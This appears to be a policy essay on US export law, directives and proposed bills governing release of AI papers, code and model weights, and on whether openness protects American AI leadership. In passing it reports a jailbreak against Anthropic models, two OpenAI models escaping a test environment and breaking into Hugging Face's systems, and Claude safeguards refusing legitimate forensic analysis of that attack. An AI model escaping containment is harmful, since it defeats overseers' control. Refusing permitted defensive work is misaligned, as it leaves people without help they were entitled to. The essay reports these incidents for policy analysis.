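As of early December 2026, the United States has never required a developer to get permission before publishing an AI paper, the code behind it or a language model's weights. It has imposed limits only on chips, on weights that their owners keep private and, for 18 days in June 2026, on the use of two closed models. Congress and the White House are considering proposals that would go further, some aimed at American developers and others at Chinese ones.

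### Why export law leaves published research alone

The Export Administration Regulations restrict what people may send out of the United States. They cover goods such as chips and also "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an employee who is a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, called a "deemed export".

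The regulations do not cover published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it and is free to pass it on, for example through libraries, open conferences or public websites. The exemption also covers manuscripts that researchers send to editors or conference organisers, intending them to become public if accepted.

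Google's release of the Transformer paper and code met these conditions at every stage, so the company needed no export licence, even though anyone in Beijing could download both.

Unpublished results can be exempt too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts work whose results researchers ordinarily publish, if they have not accepted restrictions on publishing them for commercial or security reasons. According to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it. The Transformer team could therefore discuss unfinished work with foreign colleagues.

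This second exemption ends when a company decides to keep its results secret. If Google had made the Transformer a trade secret, the design would have come under the regulations. Google would not necessarily have needed a licence to share it, because the regulations require one only for certain items, destinations, users and purposes, but the government would have had the power to require one. If a laboratory holds back a paper for six months, the research may fall under the same rules during that time.

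The exemption for published material has two exceptions. Some encryption software remains subject to export controls after publication, and so do computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The Commerce Department added the rule on gun files in 2020, which suggests it could write a similar one for model weights.

Such a rule would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code. Weights are a harder case because nobody writes them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

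### The 2023 order and the first study of open weights

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was the first major federal measure on advanced AI models. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the government on those models, including safety test results and how they protected the weights. It did not stop anyone from releasing weights, but it directed the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of releasing them.

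NTIA, the Commerce Department agency responsible for telecommunications and information policy, published the study in July 2024. The agency wrote that restrictions might make it harder to misuse models trained on biological data, and might keep rival countries from building on American models to gain an advantage in research. But they would also make advanced models harder for outsiders to examine. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and advised the government to monitor the risks so that it could act later if necessary.

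President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues found that by July, the United States had voluntary guidelines that could apply to open-weight models but no enforceable rules written for them.

### The diffusion rule

In the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The bureau reasoned that a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. It controlled weights rather than designs because designs and their supporting code were often already public, or were easier to work out than new weights were to train.

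According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the control covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting such a model's weights to any country would require a licence, with exceptions for certain companies in 18 allied countries and territories, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. The rule did not restrict customers abroad from using a model through its owner's service.

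It also did not restrict open weights. The bureau wrote that "consistent with its general practice" it would not require a licence to export them, and cited the 2024 study. *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary by another law firm, Akin Gump, also lists freely available weights as exempt.

Under this exemption, an American company that had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would generally have needed a licence to sell the weights to a company in Brazil, but it could have posted them without one on Hugging Face, where anyone in Brazil or China could download them. The exemption made little practical difference at the time, since training even Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had taken well under half the threshold number of operations.

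The control on weights never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with paperwork.

### Official support for open models

The White House went further in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*, which has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The plan leaves developers to decide whether to release a model, but directs the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It proposes giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power and helping small businesses adopt open models. It also makes the strategic argument that open models could become global standards in business and research, so the United States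 should want the leading ones to be American.

The plan is a set of recommendations. It did not change the law on releasing weights or commit the government to accepting open models from other countries.

### The June 2026 directive

The Trump administration's next major step concerned closed models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos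 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports a much more serious account from David Sacks, previously the White House's AI adviser. He said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could help make a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

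The restrictions soon ended. In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In a notice quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the controls. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

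Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

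### What the directive revealed about weights

Lawyers doubted that Commerce could treat the use of a model as an export. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security had explained that potential access to technology does not release it, because nothing is revealed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this reasoning to Fable, whose users send a prompt and receive an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. Commerce could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities by distillation. Yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though a recipient might also reconstruct their source code.

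In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive on similar grounds.

The legal case for controlling unpublished weights is much stronger. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. A control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some needed to fix the jailbreak, but it would not have cut off Fable's ordinary users, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

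The Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for published software. That seems a weak defence for the weights, which Anthropic has never made public. Meta could make that argument far more easily for Llama, which anyone can download.

American export regulations do not cover a model's weights once the developer has published them, even though anyone in the world can then use them. The law therefore gives the government more power over the companies that share the least. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, and that China's support for open models takes advantage of this.

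The hours or weeks before a release are a possible exception, because the weights are not yet published. Commerce might try to send the developer a letter like Anthropic's, and the developer could answer that the model is fundamental research intended for publication. This defence might work for a university, but it would be harder for a company that had kept its training methods secret. Commerce has not publicly tested the question.

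### The July debate over Chinese models

On 16 July, two weeks after Fable returned, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. The model's strength set off a debate in Washington about whether Americans should be allowed to use Chinese open-weight models.

Officials focused on distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using large-scale, covert distillation to steal American technology. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought some Chinese companies would almost certainly be added to the Entity List. But he quoted Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, who did not think distillation could explain K3's performance.

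One measure under discussion is adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American exports. This would restrict what Moonshot could buy but would not by itself stop an American from downloading Kimi. Another is Treasury sanctions, which could forbid Americans to do business with the company. But the law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and Moonshot could argue that the exemption covers freely downloadable weights.

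Executive Order 13873, a 2019 order on foreign information technology, may be a better legal basis for a ban. Harvard Law Review considers it a poor fit for the Anthropic case because it was meant for imports. For the same reason, it suits a Chinese model better. In 2024, the Commerce Department used powers under the order to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

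The technology industry quickly opposed broad restrictions. The open letter led by Microsoft and Nvidia appeared on 24 July, and ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, soon counted 77 signatories. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google added their names within days, after others noticed their absence. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it opposed a ban. The Atlantic Council, a policy institute, also argued against excluding models simply because they were developed in China.

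On the same day as the letter, the United States joined the other economies of APEC, a forum of Pacific countries, in a statement signed in Chengdu, China. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, the statement endorsed the development of open-source AI with strong security assurance. The American government was thus supporting open models in general while considering a ban on the leading Chinese ones.

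Some proposals fell between a ban and free access. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends testing every model, American or Chinese, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A model that failed could not enter the American market. This would avoid singling out China, but American developers would also have to pass the tests before releasing weights at home.

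The debate did not lead to a ban. *China blows past America on AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described the White House and Congress as still considering several proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) was still asking in early November what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

China may restrict its own models first. Cheung and Wang describe an emerging policy under which companies could release basic models freely but would need a security review to release frontier models and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China.

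### Whether a ban could be enforced

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints, the places where a government can still stop someone from getting or using a technology.

The United States could enforce a ban on a model through the websites and data centres that most people depend on. A writer in Tech Policy Press argues that users would have to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The writer compares such a ban to gun control, which many governments enforce even though some criminals still get guns.

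This overstates how much people depend on such companies. In March 2023, when Meta was giving the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, somebody leaked them through BitTorrent, which lets users copy files directly from one another. Chinese websites also host models, and an American court could not easily make them stop.

A ban could probably keep the largest Chinese models out of most American companies' products, but it could not keep small ones off private computers. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so a user would need at least 18 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each just to hold them. Few people own that much equipment, and most would have to rent it from a company that could refuse. But Willison runs a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 27 billion weights on his laptop.

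### Approval before release

The administration has also begun to review advanced American models. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that the administration had not published its review framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. A company that plans to release weights therefore cannot be sure whether it should consult the government first.

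*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals in Congress that would put such powers into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws, and none had passed by 4 December.

The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would affect the release of weights most directly because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If a regulator mistakenly approves a closed model, it can order the company to switch the model off. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a careful regulator would probably demand stronger evidence of safety before approving their release.

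Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but it could still let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model. The lack of a fixed standard would make the regulator's decision harder for a developer to predict.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The liability could matter more to open-weight developers than the evaluators would. Anthropic can watch how customers use Claude and correct a fault for everyone at once, but Meta can do neither for copies of Llama on other people's computers. The effect on open-weight developers would depend largely on whether they remained liable after someone else altered the model. The draft would also let the government require limits on how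 fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

All three proposals regulate models, so a paper like *Attention Is All You Need* would remain free to publish.

### A trade of antitrust protection for weights

Under one proposal, the government would encourage American companies to release weights. Leading AI laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate in ways that harm competition. They want to work together against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models, without risking a lawsuit.

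The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, suggests granting this protection only to laboratories that release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute believes that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. It also expects regular releases to lower prices, since any company with servers could compete to offer the models.

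The plan depends on how much the laboratories want the protection. A company that fears distillation more than it values cooperation could decline the bargain and keep all its weights private. Congress would also have to define a "capable" model strictly enough to prevent laboratories from meeting their side of the bargain with weak or outdated models.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Effect on papers, code or weights | Developers affected | Status in early December 2026 |
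|---|---|---|---|
| Export exemptions for published information and fundamental research | Leave papers, code and weights free once public, with exceptions for some encryption software and gun files | American and foreign | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Required reports on very large models; no limit on release | American | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce study of open weights (2024) | Advised against restricting weights for the time being | None | Advice only |
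| Diffusion rule (2025) | Licences to export closed weights; open weights exempt | Mainly American | Withdrawal announced May 2025 |
| *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) | Encourages release of weights | None | Policy, not law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would control remote use of restricted technology, not publication | American providers | Passed the House January 2026 |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cut off use of two closed models | Anthropic | Lifted 30 June 2026 |
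| Entity List or sanctions for Chinese AI companies | Would restrict exports to the companies or business with them | Chinese | Threatened July 2026 |
| Ban on Chinese open-weight models | Would stop American use of the weights | Chinese | Discussed, not adopted |
| Administration's review framework | Unclear whether it covers open weights | American | In use, unpublished as of October 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Could block release of dangerous models | Mainly American | Proposed |
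| MONITOR Act | Would require approval to release advanced models | Mainly American | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Could block release and would add liability | Mainly American | Discussion draft |
| Manhattan Institute's safe harbour | Would require regular release of weights after safety tests | American laboratories that opt in | Think-tank proposal |

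## Would such limits cost the United States its lead?

Nearly every limit under discussion in Washington concerns models, but opponents often cite the Transformer, which Google released as a paper and code. They predict that the United States would lose its lead if it restricted open release, and they give four reasons: outsiders improve shared work faster than its owner would, open work attracts talented people, users settle on whatever they can download, and competition keeps the country from depending on a few companies. These reasons concern different kinds of lead, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

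### From Congress to the ATOM Project

Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, told the House science committee that open research, beginning with the Transformer, had heavily influenced systems such as ChatGPT. He wanted many people to find new uses for AI, instead of a few organisations making their own models more capable. He accepted that fully open systems could attract malicious users, and said his company, Hugging Face, lets researchers restrict access to sensitive models.

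In his spoken statement, which VentureBeat reported, Delangue claimed more broadly that without open-source tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, the United States "might not be the leading country for AI". Everything he listed was software for building and running models, including "transformers", which is a Hugging Face library named after Google's design.

Stella Biderman runs EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trained the first open models in the style of GPT-3. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a Senate forum, she wrote that researchers who openly released their work had created the key components of every large language model. Her examples include the Transformer, FlashAttention and rotary position embeddings. Rotary position embeddings came from Shenzhen, so her examples support openness in general more than American openness.

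Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned senators that "overbearing regulations risk ceding our leadership to China" and that large companies would use licensing rules to keep start-ups out (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). He also claimed that the industry had "solved" the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions, which researchers still have not done. That error weakens his case on safety, but his economic argument does not depend on it.

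The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that began in August 2025, cites the Transformer's example most directly. Its organisers write that the "playbook that led Google to invent and share the Transformer" is now standard among Chinese companies, while American companies increasingly neglect it. They want several American laboratories to train open models, with at least 10,000 leading GPUs for the work. Delangue and the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Christopher Manning support the campaign.

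Biderman and the ATOM organisers mostly blame the companies' own decisions and a lack of investment. Biderman asked the government for publicly funded compute and clearer copyright law. If they are right, American AI can become closed without any new law, and avoiding legal limits will not be enough to reopen it.

By contrast, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) calls government policies that hinder American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to the country's leadership in AI.

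### The July letter

The best-known statement of this argument is the July 2026 letter from the coalition led by Microsoft and Nvidia. Its first 25 signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's later list adds OpenAI, Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and public institutions use advanced AI without training their own model or paying for the most expensive one on every task. They want the government to expand access to compute, pay for shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They admit that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. They also defend distillation as a normal way to improve models, but accept that the law should deal with people who unlawfully extract value from closed models.

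The signatories warn only of driving innovation "overseas" and do not mention China. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported this as a warning that restrictions would push users towards Chinese systems. This reading was natural while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models. But limits on American releases would take American models away from users everywhere, while a ban on Chinese models would take those models away from users in the United States, so evidence against one policy may not count against the other.

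Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and may need the buyers of those chips more as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less. Replit, which sells programming tools, builds on other companies' models and gains when they get cheaper. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Together AI and Fireworks AI, two of the later signatories, earn money by running open models for customers.

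OpenAI's signature is harder to explain. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none of which signed at first, as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown because they lead in closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. The company had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Some signatories are not American, including Mistral (French), SAP (German) and Lenovo (Chinese).

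Commercial interests do not make the argument wrong, but they do make the long list of signatures poor evidence that it is right.

### Whether outsiders build faster

GPT is the best example of an outsider doing more with a discovery than the company that made it. Google had the transformer design, the chips and most of the people, but OpenAI released the first successful chatbot. The ATOM organisers give a general reason to expect this. They write that closed laboratories spend most of their resources on the next model, while outside researchers can work on ideas that may take two, five or ten years to produce results.

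Biderman's example is Minerva, a language model for mathematics that Google described in June 2022 but did not release. She reports that mathematicians hardly used it because Google did not let them. Google and several academics then built Baldur, a system for formal reasoning, on top of Minerva, and the academics lost access to it when the project ended. EleutherAI set out to reproduce Minerva and released its own mathematical models about 16 months after Google's announcement. It further trained the weights of Meta's Code Llama on mathematical text.

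Google's published method therefore let outsiders build a similar model, but only after a long delay and with another company's open weights. If Google had released Minerva itself, mathematicians could have started more than a year earlier.

Delangue's example is watermarking, a way of marking text so that software can later recognise it as a model's output. Researchers at the University of Maryland tested a method on OPT, a language model that Meta had released. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into favoured and unfavoured tokens, and makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. A detector that uses the same rule counts the favoured tokens. If half the vocabulary is favoured, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A count of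 140 would be more than five standard deviations above the expected number, which almost never happens by chance.

To try this, the researchers had to change the probabilities before the model picked a token. Someone with the weights can do this freely, but a customer of a closed model usually cannot.

Outsiders did valuable work in these cases that the owner had not done, but this does not show that outsiders are faster on average, because people remember the successes and cannot count the ideas that companies developed in secret. With its reasoning models, for instance, OpenAI kept its method private and moved first.

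The cases also concern the lead in research, where outsiders' work can help a rival country. In 2025 one of the most active research topics was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers and training rewards the correct ones. According to the ATOM organisers, researchers did most of this work on Alibaba's Qwen models because those models were good at mathematics and programming. American researchers who improve these Chinese models add to American knowledge, but they also publish instructions for improving them.

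### Whether openness attracts talent

There is less evidence that openness attracts talented people. Some researchers left Google after it restricted papers, but many of those who left DeepMind joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep their best methods secret. The ATOM organisers themselves write that a large proportion of leading scientists in the United States have joined closed research organisations. Pay and access to compute apparently matter more to many of them than the freedom to publish.

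Students and academics may respond differently because they need published work to build a career. Casado argued that academics cannot afford to train large models, so without open ones they could not take part in the research. Biderman reported meeting French and Chinese doctoral students whose projects their American peers "would not dream of". Of the five largest publicly released language models when she wrote, only the smallest came from the United States. Five academic institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had trained a model with 20 billion weights or more, but no American one had.

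The students told Biderman they could do this work because their governments had paid for the compute. Her evidence therefore supports public spending much more directly than free release of weights. If the government stopped American companies from releasing large models, American students could still publish papers and study Chinese models. Some might lose interest or move abroad, but no one has measured how many. A useful study would follow young researchers who worked on open models and compare their careers with those of similar people who did not.

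### Whether users settle on what they can download

Much better data exist on worldwide use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models, mainly through downloads from Hugging Face. It also counted derivatives, the new versions that people make by fine-tuning a released model. A derivative shows more commitment than a download because somebody has spent time and compute adapting the model.

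| Model family | Highest monthly share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | 57% in December 2023 | at most 4% |
| Llama (United States) | 44% in August 2024 | 11% |
| Qwen (China) | 69% in February 2026 | 69% |

Users do gather around one family of models, but they have changed families twice in little more than two years. They moved even faster on OpenRouter, where Llama's share of traffic among each month's ten most-used open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% of this traffic by January 2026.

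Lambert and Brand also found that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because most people choose the best model available. If a limit on American releases kept American open models even slightly behind Chinese ones, large numbers of developers could switch to Chinese models while the limit was in force.

But a country can win users back. To compare models of similar size and age, Lambert and Brand use this ratio:

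RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

The relative adoption metric (RAM) divides a model's downloads by the number that the tenth most-downloaded model in its size class had at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after 180 days, so it had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, another American model, scored 17.0 after a week and 11.0 after 60 days. Both models reached these scores while Qwen led the market as a whole.

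The figures fit the argument that American developers should keep releasing good models. They fit less well with the fear that a few years of restrictions would make those developers permanently lose users worldwide. Some users do stay with a model family, since Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives during most of a year when they had few new releases.

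The effect of a limit would also depend on where the government set the threshold. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and a rule for only the most advanced models would not cover them. Download counts alone understate the effect of such a rule, because automated software tests repeatedly download small models, and developers often make good small models by distilling large ones. Even so, the United States would lose far more users under a rule covering every language model than under one covering only the largest.

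China's own rules matter too, because users abroad can adopt only the Chinese models that China allows to be exported. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. They would cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not accessing it through a service. If China withholds the weights of its best models, American limits would drive fewer users to Chinese ones.

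An American ban on Chinese models would do little to change which models the rest of the world uses. Brookings compares such a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices at home and faster Chinese dominance abroad. Other causes, such as Chinese subsidies, make the effect of the tariffs hard to judge, but the comparison is right about foreign customers. A developer in Brazil could still download Kimi or Qwen whatever Congress decided, and would choose an American model only if it were better or cheaper.

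### Whether competition prevents dependence

The remaining argument is about what happens to American customers when a few companies control all the good models. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* predicts that restrictions would push start-ups towards a handful of closed services, with prices "set by the very incumbents advocating for restrictions". The prediction about prices is reasonable, but describing the incumbents as advocates of restrictions is less fair, because by early August OpenAI and Google had signed the letter against restrictions and Anthropic had also come out against a ban.

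Price gives customers a strong reason to switch. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, cites Lindy, an American company that sells an AI assistant and replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash to reduce its costs. The founder of another start-up told Frank that open models had cut his personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing.

A company that depends on a model it doesn't run itself can also lose access to it. During the June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, companies that had built on them had to find a replacement, while a company running its own copy of a model could have kept using it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers and made American AI look unreliable to foreign customers. It is hard to attribute any later gain in Chinese models' popularity to the shutdown alone, because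 Kimi K3 came out about two weeks after the shutdown ended. Still, the shutdown made customers aware of a risk they had little reason to consider before.

Brookings describes another kind of dependence. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated studying an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face then worked out what had happened with the help of Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2.

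Lindy and Hugging Face both reduced their dependence on an American company by using a Chinese model. Their experience is good evidence against banning Chinese weights, but much weaker evidence about limits on American releases, since neither company used an American open model. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think-tank, warns that uncritically adopting Chinese models replaces one dependency with another.

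The new dependency is weaker, however, because DeepSeek cannot take back the copy that Lindy uses. Lindy would depend on DeepSeek only for improvements. An American open model of the same quality would reduce even that dependency, as would the ability to switch quickly between several suppliers, which Lindy has already demonstrated.

Competition of this kind mainly helps the United States lead in using AI throughout its economy, which is the lead the letter's signatories care about most. It could hurt the American lead in the best models. Anthropic loses whatever Lindy saves, and it pays for its next model partly out of revenue. If free models forced prices down far enough, the companies at the frontier might have to spend less on training. Frank thinks start-ups would put their savings into better products, and that applications will create most of the economic value anyway. He may be right,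 but the United States could still lose some of its lead in models while gaining one in applications.

### A paper compared with a set of weights

Google's paper favoured the developers with the most chips, because a company had to train its own model to benefit from it. Releasing a model's weights instead tends to help most the people who could not have afforded to train it, because anyone who downloads them gets the result of training that someone else paid for.

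Meta used more than ten times as much compute to train its largest Llama 3.1 model as DeepSeek used for V3. Because Meta released the weights, DeepSeek could download the model without owning the chips needed to train it. If Meta had published only a paper, DeepSeek would have needed those chips to reproduce the model. So although American companies' advantage in compute helped them gain more from the Transformer than their rivals did, it does not protect them in the same way when they release weights.

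Weights also lose their value sooner than published methods do. The Transformer is still in general use after more than nine years. Llama 3.1 led the open models in July 2024, but by December DeepSeek-V3 had overtaken it in rankings based on users' votes. A single release therefore gives a rival a large benefit that lasts only months, unless the rival learns something from the weights that it can use in its next model.

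The first company to make great use of Google's paper was also American, whereas a strong model released today reaches several capable Chinese developers at the same time as American ones. It is hard to know how much each side uses such a model. Lambert and Brand sort downloads by the country of the model's developer, not the downloader's, so their figures don't show how many of gpt-oss's users are Chinese.

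American companies have also, in effect, limited themselves by withholding their best weights and methods. The United States still has the best models but has lost its lead in downloadable ones. This suggests that when a country's companies withhold their weights, the country loses users long before it loses its lead at the frontier, if it loses that lead at all.

The comparison is a poor test because the United States also restricted China's access to chips in those years, and American companies raised much more money. Any harm from secrecy may also take years to appear. Almost five and a half years passed between the Transformer paper and ChatGPT, so if secrecy in 2023 prevented a discovery, the effect might not be noticeable until 2028 or later. This possible delay is a fair defence of the ATOM Project's position, but it also means that the current lead cannot settle whether the position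 is right.

### What researchers would lose without weights

Supporters of open weights can reply that the comparison with 2017 leaves out how much research has changed. A paper was nearly enough to repeat the work then, because a single machine could train the full Transformer. The leading companies no longer describe how they build their best models, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the work even with a description. Most researchers can now examine methods close to the frontier only through weights. The ATOM organisers call weights and data "the core currency of recent AI research", and the experiments on OPT and Qwen support this.

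This reply is strong but needs two qualifications. Weights reveal a model's network but not the data and methods used to train it. The best American models are also already closed, so researchers would lose nothing at first from a limit on releasing them.

The loss would grow if the government set a threshold and never raised it. The Biden administration's diffusion rule set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, about 2.6 times the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Compute for leading models has been growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so an open developer that started at Llama's level and kept that pace would cross the threshold after about eight months. A similar fixed threshold for open weights would eventually leave American academics studying either old American models or new Chinese ones.

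Limits on releasing weights might also discourage companies from publishing papers. A company can describe a model in detail without releasing its weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 and DeepMind did with Chinchilla. But since GPT-4, the most detailed descriptions of large models have usually come with weights, as they did for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A company that releases weights reveals the network's design anyway, so it loses little by explaining it. If the law barred that company from releasing the weights, it would have a reason to keep the design secret.

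Biderman's account of copyright law supports this worry. She wrote that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open but held back because the law was unclear. Some companies that still released weights had stopped describing their training data. Uncertainty about a licensing rule for weights could likewise make companies disclose less than the law allows. An explicit exemption for papers and code, like the one in existing export rules, would reduce the effect. Any estimate of its size is a guess, because the United States has never had such a licensing rule.

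Foreign governments could also react. In its study of open weights, NTIA warned that either releasing American weights widely or restricting them could have unpredictable effects abroad. For example, some countries might respond by restricting open-source systems.

### The version that the Transformer supports

The history of the Transformer is direct evidence against restricting the publication of methods and code. A ban on publishing the Transformer paper in 2017 would probably have delayed the large GPT models, and might have deprived American companies of rotary position embeddings. A similar restriction today could do similar damage, as long as American developers still have more compute than their rivals for building on the methods and code they share.

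The case against restricting weights needs other evidence, which differs for each kind of lead. For worldwide use, Lambert and Brand's figures are more relevant than the events of 2017. They make it likely that American developers would lose users under a broad limit on American weights, though fewer if the limit covered only the largest models. For research, the work on OPT and Qwen shows that outside researchers need weights, but most of that work does not require the world's most capable model.

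The weakest claim is that limits on frontier weights would make the United States lose its lead in the best models. To support it, someone would have to show that American developers learn more from what outsiders do with released weights than Chinese developers save by downloading them. The July letter does not include that comparison.

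## Would keeping research and weights closed protect the lead?

People who want American AI companies to keep their work closed are also trying to protect the American lead. They argue that China saves more by downloading American methods and weights than the United States gains by sharing them. Their case is stronger for weights than for methods, because a rival without the weights has to pay for its own training but may rediscover a secret method within months.

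### The case for closing

Published weights save a rival the cost of training. A Chinese company that would have spent, say, $2 billion to match an American model can download the model instead and spend the money improving it. Helen Toner (2026), who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and once sat on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee in written testimony that weights are widely considered the intellectual property that frontier companies most need to protect.

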